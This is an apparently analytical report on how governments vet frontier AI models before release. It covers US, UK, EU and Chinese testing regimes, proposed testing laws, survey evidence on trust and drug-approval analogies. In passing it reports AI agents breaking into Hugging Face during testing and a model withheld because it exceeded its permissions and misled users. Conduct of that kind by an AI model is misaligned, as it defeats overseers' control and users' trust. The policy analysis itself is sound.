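CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish assessments of models. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while the administration put the executive order into effect, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The administration completed the framework two months later, but ABC News found in November that the centre was still publishing nothing. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

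The centre had already become less visible. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. Within a week it removed the announcement from its website without explanation, as ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports.

CAISI still tests models and shares its findings inside the government, so its work may still lead to repairs, but outsiders can see few signs that it does. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. However, the developers wrote those documents and may have left out findings that the US government wanted to keep private.

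Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Without published assessments, outsiders cannot check whether this has happened. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

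### Britain's borrowed access

UK AISI has published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, including some that made the developers look bad. It has no regulatory powers, though Transformer reports that the institute feeds its work into British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its main weakness is that it tests models developed in other countries.

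In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the news came just after the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

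A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that the institute had tested Astra before release. Both accounts could be true if American testers went first. De Zoete also acknowledged that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to some US organisations.

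Access improved within weeks. On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan did not list all the models, so his statement doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

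Britain can now test a model before release only if the developer and, in practice, the American government agree. This matters to most of the world because UK AISI's reports are among the few independent results on frontier models that anyone can read.

### Binding rules in Europe and China

The European Commission has legal powers that American and British testers lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a Europe-wide risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to add safeguards. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to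 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the Act doesn't require developers to wait for approval, so a company can release a model in Europe that the Commission has never tested. A later recall order would do little about weights that people had already copied. The Act also protects the confidentiality of what the Commission learns and doesn't require it to publish its test results.

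The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about which events count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

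China requires a check before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The rules on algorithm filing give the regulator 30 working days once the paperwork is complete. The Interim Measures set no time limit for the security assessment, so the official texts don't show the total wait before launch.

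The assessment covers mainly what a model will write. Under a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, developers should test models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should. These refusal rates don't measure whether a model is able to take over a company's network.

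The Chinese scheme has the firmest power to stop a release, since a covered service can't lawfully launch without completing the process. But it is a poor template for catching the dangers Western testers look for. It also doesn't apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so it would not have covered an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a developer's own tests.

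### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

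The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the companies don't have to use a common auditor or testing method, so two of them could pass audits that examined quite different things.

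On December 3, according to CNA, the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. The auditors may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. That is workable if they help write the standards, but they would then be less independent of what they check.

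An auditor under the accord examines the developer's controls, not what the model can do. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after staff missed or failed to act on several warnings, and a good audit of the alarms might have exposed that weakness in advance. That audit would not have revealed that Astra could break into well-protected software. An auditor that finds serious faults has no authority over the release, and a company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another the next year.

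### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of their tests secret. A detailed report on which attacks a model can carry out would help criminals choose a model to use and foreign spies choose one to steal. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train their models on them, and a good score would mean less. Developers may also refuse to hand over unreleased models if they expect competitors to read about them.

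Semafor also argues that the main use of the framework is to give the US government a head start on new hacking abilities. The government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway, both for defence and for its own offensive operations. Semafor concedes that secret tests do little for public confidence, but suggests that the government has less to hide than critics fear, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe.

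These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, unfixed software flaws and company secrets, but they are much weaker reasons to hide how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or which kinds of ability trigger a review.

Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have seen the rules. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that knows the criteria can submit its model early and keep to its launch date. A small one may not learn that its model is covered until officials call, and would then have to choose between delaying the launch and annoying the government.

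In August, five Democratic senators argued that customers in America and abroad may turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly cut off access to American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a law to replace the improvised process.

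De Mooy proposes a middle course. For decades, she notes, the American government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies know their obligations, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Under a similar rule for AI, it would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. The amount of computing used in training could serve as a first screen, because a developer knows it in advance. It could not be the only criterion, since further training can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the computing threshold.

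Under her plan, each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt notice of any restriction.

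These figures would show whether reviews overran, and a breakdown by company would show whether the government kept some developers waiting much longer than others. They would not show whether the tests were any good. If the government reviewed 20 models and restricted none, the models might have been safe or the tests too easy. Publishing the figures would pose little risk to security, although spies would learn from notice of a restriction that the model was worth stealing.

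The Federation of American Scientists would go further and have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take some time, but it would separate the people who test models from those who decide what the results should mean.

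### Proposals for compulsory testing

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and after substantial modifications, and to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

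The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore provides for access and the power to stop a release more clearly than the executive order does. It also settles what happens when time runs out, one of De Mooy's main worries.

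The bill would not have covered some of the dangers that developers have found in their own models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its permissions and misled users, and neither fault is on the bill's list. A review before release would also do nothing about accidents during training or testing.

Much depends on what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If each had required a 30-day review, the reviews would have taken 150 days in total, or 300 with extensions. If none had counted, the model people were using by the end would have been quite different from the one the NSA tested. The bill leaves the detailed rules to the Commerce Department.

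In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a wider scheme, with compulsory third-party tests and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks, comparing AI to cars, aircraft and drugs (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*). On November 30 he extended the idea to the training and internal use of models. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

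| | American AI Security Act | Amodei's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | The NSA | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| When | Before release and after substantial changes | Also covers training and internal use |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research |
| Power to stop | Developer must generally follow recommendations | Government can block training or deployment if safeguards lag behind abilities |
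| Time | 30 days, extendable by 30 | 60–90 days before a new model helps to build later ones |

The list of dangers in Amodei's column comes from his June essay. The 60 to 90 days are a waiting period before a more capable model can work on its successors, so they don't have to delay its release to customers.

Congress had passed neither proposal by the start of December. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* says that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made some AI safety law more likely.

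### Objections to compulsory testing, and replies

The government may not have enough testers. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn. At 30 days per model, one team would have finished only one of them in that time, and keeping up with Google alone would have taken four teams. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to make up the shortfall. The federally funded centres could supply some of both, and Amodei's licensed testers could take on work that doesn't require access to secrets.

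If the NSA had too much work to meet the bill's deadline, some models would go through untested. It might be fairer to let only simple updates through by default, and to allow one further extension, with published reasons, for a model that had already failed part of its tests. Even then, compulsory testing would be of little use without the money to carry it out.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever runs it. If testing took the bill's full 60 days and no other launch work happened during that time, a model with a selling life of 180 days would lose a third of it. Submitting the model early would avoid much of this loss.

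Political misuse is a more serious objection, because there is already some evidence for it. The White House removed the head of CAISSI, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Hindustan Times reports that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Officials with the legal power to block models could use it to punish one company or reward its competitor.

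To address this, Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four kinds of danger and adding protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). The limit helps less than it might because one of the four is automated AI research, which nearly every frontier model now does to some extent. Measurable thresholds would leave officials less discretion but make it harder to stop a model with an unforeseen danger.

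A stronger reply is that the government already has this power without a new law. It shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a testing law or published criteria. A law that set narrow grounds, required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal could leave officials with less freedom than they have now, provided it also limited their use of export controls for the same purpose. The objection would still hold if the law only added a new power to the existing ones.

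Critics such as Brivael Le Pogam also expect large developers to shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so its support for compulsory testing deserves some suspicion. OpenAI's lobbying for a stronger CAISSI does too, because OpenAI has a long relationship with it.

However, the present arrangement already favours the incumbents, who have seen a framework that most of their smaller rivals have not. Published thresholds and publicly funded testers would reduce that advantage. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. An industry writing a law purely for its own benefit would more likely ask for compliance to protect it from liability.

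Open models are the hardest case for review because American law can't make a Chinese developer submit a model before it publishes the weights, and anyone can then download them. UK AISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on its hacking tests. If a review delayed the best American models by two months, the gap between the models publicly available from each country would shrink to between two and five months. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but would not affect private users or criminals.

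Compulsory testing could still give defenders time to repair their systems before a comparable open model appears, and it would cover downloadable models from American developers. But if the NSA doesn't share the results, the delay will cost the developer just as much and protect far fewer systems.

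## Whether vetting makes people trust and use AI

Vetting can speed up adoption only if people hear about it, trust the model more because of it, and use the model more as a result.

Trusting an AI system is different from using it, and trust is warranted only when the system's actual properties justify it. Someone who has read admiring articles about a chatbot but never opened it may trust it without good reason. A hospital may have warranted trust in a system because of excellent evidence that it reads scans accurately, but lack the money to buy it. An office worker may use a system every day because her employer requires it, but trust it very little.

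Gallup found similar gaps between trust and use when it asked Americans about financial advice in spring 2026. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but only about a third of those who had sought advice in the past year had gone to one. About a fifth of advice-seekers had used AI, though only 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in its expertise. Price probably explains part of this, since a human adviser costs much more than a chatbot.

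In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults in May 2026, more than a quarter said they had used AI for medical information in the past week, and just as many said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

### Three ways vetting could raise trust

Vetting can give buyers information they couldn't get themselves. That information is useful only if they understand it and it concerns something they care about. A company that wants software to answer customers' emails learns little from a score on virology questions.

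A pass can also signal safety to buyers who don't understand the test, if developers of unsafe models would expect to lose money by seeking one. Suppose a pass brings $100 million in extra profit, and a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20%. If the test costs $30 million, including the cost of delay, the developer of a safe model expects to gain $60 million and the developer of an unsafe one expects to lose $10 million. If developers know whether their models are safe, only those with safe models will seek a pass.

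If the test costs a few thousand dollars, both developers will take it. A pass is still informative, because a safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. But an unsafe model has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, so a pass is much less informative if developers can retake the test and hide their failures. A cheap test therefore needs a public record of every attempt.

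Finally, vetting can give people someone to hold responsible. A tester that publishes a wrong verdict can lose its reputation, and a developer that publicly claims its model is safe may have to defend that claim in court. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, suggests that audits could document that a company followed recognised practices when it decided to deploy a model. That may reassure a buyer, but the same document could help the company avoid paying damages for harm.

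### Why companies don't publish everything

Economic theory suggests that companies would publish their test results even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose models are spread evenly along a safety scale from 0 to 100, each developer can prove its score for free, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every developer stays silent, buyers expect 50, so developers with higher scores gain by publishing. Buyers then realise that the silent developers are all below 50 and expect 25 from them, so developers above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing.

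The argument holds only under conditions that frontier AI often doesn't meet. One is that proof costs nothing. If proof costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers scoring below 20, the least safe fifth, publish nothing. A developer at 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing and also 10 by staying silent, because silent developers average 10.

Buyers must also be able to understand the results. If only 30% of them can, and the rest assume every developer scores 50, publishing brings 30% of the benefit at the same cost. Developers then publish only if they score above the cut-off, *t*, where 0.3 × (*t* − *t*/2) = 10. This gives a cut-off of about 67, so two-thirds of developers stay silent. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, some people worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

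Buyers can't judge a developer for withholding test results if they don't know the results exist. A developer that runs ten tests can announce only the six best results. It can also mention a bad result only in a long system card, as OpenAI did with Astra's supply-chain attacks. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a list of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do but aren't outright misconduct.

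The theory is also harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because the harm mostly falls on people who aren't buying the model. A company choosing a coding agent has little financial reason to pay less for one that might help a stranger make a virus. The developer therefore loses few sales by staying silent about that danger, even if every buyer is well informed. This is probably the best economic argument for compulsory publication.

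### What people say they want

The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy-four percent of respondents agreed they would be "more willing to trust an AI system" if it were "assured by an independent third party", one of eight conditions they were asked about.

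That was the least popular of the eight conditions. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, with 86%, and clear accountability when something goes wrong got 82%. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, so the answers show that people like the idea of outside checks, but not how much more they would pay or how much speed or convenience they would give up for them.

Americans prefer independent testers to government ones. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey from spring 2025 in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. People could choose more than one. The survey also found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But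 slower development is a vague sacrifice, and the question did not involve giving up a product they use.

Support was even higher a year later. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a survey of 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, in which 89% supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their strongest models. Independent review before deployment also had 89% support, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. The published answers to the question about releasing test results include no neutral or "not sure" option, which may have raised the share in favor.

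When the same survey asked who could better judge whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the US government, and 14% chose Anthropic, the model's developer. Many people therefore want someone to check AI but have no opinion on whose judgment to trust.

An official verdict might also reassure some people and alienate others. AP-NORC (2026) found that after the presidential election, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Testing itself is less divisive. In a 2026 poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported the Trump White House's proposal to evaluate AI before release, and 5% opposed it.

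### Use has grown without trust

In Quinnipiac University surveys, the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Despite that headline, the share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was about 21% in both surveys.

Other surveys mostly agree. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that AI use had increased significantly in a year while trust remained low and largely unchanged. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026 (Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026)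 and Gallup's survey a year earlier).

AI use may not grow steadily. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Expectations about AI's effect on the country barely changed, so a general loss of faith in AI doesn't seem to explain the drop in use.

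ChatGPT, the best-known case of adoption without official approval, grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 1.2 billion by September 2026. A model can therefore spread quickly without approval, so anyone who claims that vetting speeds up adoption has to show that growth would have been even faster with it.

With public vetting, people might have adopted AI faster for some purposes. In the Quinnipiac survey, 51% of people used AI for research but only 20% for medical advice. People who readily ask a chatbot to compare two phones may want better evidence before asking it about a lump they have found. If so, vetting could increase high-stakes use even if it added few new users.

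There is little sign that people avoid AI because of a lack of rules. In the Annenberg survey, 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 63% of heavy users. With groups of 253 and 483 people, that difference could be due to chance. Non-users were much more likely to expect AI to be bad for the country (54%, compared with 29% of heavy users). A safety test before release might do little to change that, because showing that a model can't build a weapon won't reassure someone who expects AI to destroy jobs.

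### What the correlations can and can't show

People who trust AI use it more. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. But trust could lead people to use AI, good experiences with AI could lead them to trust it, or something else, such as youth or training, could lead to both.

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to try to separate the causes of trust. One factor combined people's belief that current laws make AI safe with their confidence in the institutions that develop and use it. This factor had by far the strongest link to trust, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. The result is often the best figure available to supporters of vetting.

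This evidence is weaker than it looks. Being confident that companies will use AI in the public interest is very close to trusting AI, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. All the answers also come from one survey at one time, and the model predicts whether people accept AI in society, not whether they use it. The separate correlation between thinking regulation adequate and using AI was 0.45, so the two share about 20% of their variation. Differences between countries may account for some of that. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to think the rules adequate (55% vs. 37%) and to use AI regularly (80% vs. 58%).

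83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so their opinions of the safeguards can't rest on much knowledge. If even national laws go unnoticed, a test report from a specialist institute will reach few people unless they learn of it through journalists, employers or the product itself.

### Experiments with certificates

An experiment can avoid these problems by showing similar people the same system with and without a certificate. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that labels increased people's stated trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high.

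Later results have been less favourable. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change those judgements, but it made people think the AI would be easier to use and more benevolent. An increase in trust that comes only from the label isn't warranted, because the label contains no information about the car.

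In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues measured something closer to actual use. They asked 520 people in an online panel based in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to hand to an adviser. Some got an AI adviser with no assurance, some got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections, and some got it with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. A comparison group got a human adviser.

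| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average invested | Median invested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly among the three AI advisers. A test designed for such uneven data also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.417), although the higher median for the adviser with a proof suggests there could be one.

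The experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect on spending. Based on the spread of the answers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from 9% less money invested to 20% more. A model with a 180-day selling life would need to sell 20% more to make up for a 30-day delay. The most favourable effect compatible with this data would therefore only just make up for that delay, if customers for frontier models behaved like people investing imaginary money.

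The researchers then told half of the participants that the adviser had earned 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. On average, people rated a successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and an unsuccessful one's at 3.42, even though the text said that market conditions had contributed to the result. Trust fell after a loss whether or not the AI had a certificate, and the certificate did not clearly make the fall smaller or larger.

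Tausch and colleagues discuss several reasons why certificates may do so little. Participants may not have noticed or understood them. They also describe earlier work on website seals, which suggests that a seal raises trust in a doubtful site but adds nothing if people already trust the site enough. That could apply to ChatGPT, which most potential users have heard of and many have tried. A certificate might help an unknown developer much more than OpenAI.

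People can also assume that a seal covers more than it does. Researchers found that a 1990s seal for online shops raised shoppers' expectations of the products, even though it covered only business practices and security. If a frontier model publicly passed a cybersecurity test, some users could likewise think its medical advice had passed too. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that a system should earn the label "trustworthy" from independent evidence of its effects in real use, over time and in different settings. Testing before release can provide only the beginning of that evidence.

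### Companies as buyers

Companies may respond to vetting more than the public does, because they can hire people to read test reports and have more to lose from a bad purchase. Tausch and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with professional buyers for this reason.

*Frontier AI Auditing* claims that credible audits would encourage hesitant companies and government agencies to adopt AI, and would help audited developers win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. The paper expects these benefits but doesn't measure them. The Skadden lawyers warned their clients that American government contracts may already give developers an incentive to be audited.

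Audits could increase adoption even if they left trust unchanged, because companies could share one assessment instead of each paying for its own. Suppose 1,000 companies would each spend $50,000 checking a model before buying it. One public audit for $5 million that replaced those checks would save $45 million, and some companies that couldn't afford their own check could buy the model. Insurers could also encourage adoption by charging less to cover a model that had passed. The benefit shrinks if customers still have to test the model with their own data and software, as many would.

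Unpredictable government review can also discourage companies from using AI. After the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers may worry more about losing access to a model than about whether anyone has tested it.

Many workplaces have adopted AI without waiting for much assurance. Gillespie and colleagues found that three in four employees said their organisation used AI, but only two in five said it had a policy on generative AI, which produces text or images. Most of those who used AI at work used free public tools instead of ones their employer provided. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company rules, and two in three had relied on its output without evaluating it. Requiring outside audits of the AI tools a company buys has little effect on staff who open ChatGPT in a browser.

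None of these surveys or experiments isolates the effect of pre-release vetting on whether people adopt a frontier model. The experiments used imaginary banks and cars, and the surveys can't separate vetting from everything else that changed at the same time. A developer could run a better study by showing an independent test report to a randomly chosen half of its prospective business customers, then comparing how much each half bought and used over the next six months. Including a model that had done badly on the tests would show whether customers were responding to the results or just to the existence of a report.

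### When the results are alarming

Developers might reasonably fear that publishing bad results will drive customers away. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a similar kind of disclosure on 2,610 people who used a flattering AI system. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, and the rest saw a warning that the system was sycophantic, which in some cases also explained the effects.

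The plain notice made no measurable difference. The sycophancy warning had small effects, lowering people's moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. If you picked one person who had seen the warning and one who had seen no label, the person who saw no label would report a higher likelihood of returning about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

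That is worse than just losing customers, because the developer loses a little goodwill while the users who stay are almost as exposed to bad advice as before. This suggests that a finding like this does more good if the developer uses it to fix the model than if the public has to act on it.

Alarming news doesn't always make AI less popular, either. In late September 2026, UK AISI published its results on Astra's supply-chain attacks, and the press reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey from October 1 to 5, found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably, up from 42% a month earlier, and 45% unfavourably, down from 51%. The survey is evidence that such disclosures don't have to cause a collapse in confidence. It doesn't show that they reassured anyone, because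 the White House accord came in the same week and some of the change may be sampling error.

If publishing a bad result did lower trust in a dangerous or unreliable model, the vetting would have worked. Suppose half of users trust each of two models, one safe and one not. After an independent body publishes its tests, 70% trust the safe model and 30% trust the other. Total adoption might not rise, so *A*, the gain from faster adoption, could be zero. People would still be better off, because more of them would be relying on the safe model. Average trust would remain 50%, so a poll about AI in general would miss the improvement.

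## What medicines, cars and aircraft show about public testing

Public bodies have tested medicines, restaurants, cars and aircraft for decades, and researchers have measured what then happened to products, sales and injuries. Nobody has comparable data on frontier AI, so evidence from these older industries can help in judging whether delay is tolerable and whether visible vetting changes what people buy.

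### The medicines that never arrived

In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress tightened American drug law. Until then, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. The new law also required proof that the drug worked and removed the time limit.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to 15 years of earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

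The loss would have been worth bearing if the missing drugs had mostly been useless, but Peltzman found only weak signs of this. The American Medical Association doubted that 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 worked at all, compared with 2 of 94 later ones. But Illinois's public assistance programme, which paid for drugs on a list of cheap, effective ones, covered 31% of the drugs from 1946–62 and 27% of those from 1964–70. Doctors also gave up on poor drugs without being told to, and those the association rated badly lost about 13% of their market share each year.

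Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition, and saved much less by avoiding useless drugs. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

Other causes could explain part of the fall. Researchers may have already made the easiest discoveries, and thalidomide may have made companies more cautious. Both should have affected Britain too, where thalidomide had been on sale, yet the American flow of new drugs fell by 54% relative to Britain's. The 1973 calculation also leaves out safety, which is a more serious limitation. Peltzman acknowledges that his method is inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, although he says a separate analysis of them made the law look worse.

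The study's main lesson for AI is that the products a rule prevents are easy to overlook. It is a poor guide to the size of that loss, because the 1962 law made companies prove that each drug worked, whereas the main proposals for AI would test for danger. Those tests would also cost very little compared with a large developer's revenue. And patients can stop buying a drug that doesn't work, but they can't protect themselves that way when someone uses an AI model to hack their hospital, because they never bought the model.

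The law also covered testing before a drug went on sale. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market, but some doctors had received it for experimental use, which was only lightly regulated. From 1962, companies had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could stop a trial. Congress has not yet set similar rules for AI tests, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

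### Approvals just before a deadline

Complaints about slow approval eventually led to deadlines. Under agreements dating from 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

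In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the agency's strongest safety warnings, but said some were also missing from the FDA's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data showed safety problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

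The main finding still held after the correction, but it rests on small numbers, roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. Drugs were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or difficult drugs may have taken longer to review and been riskier from the start.

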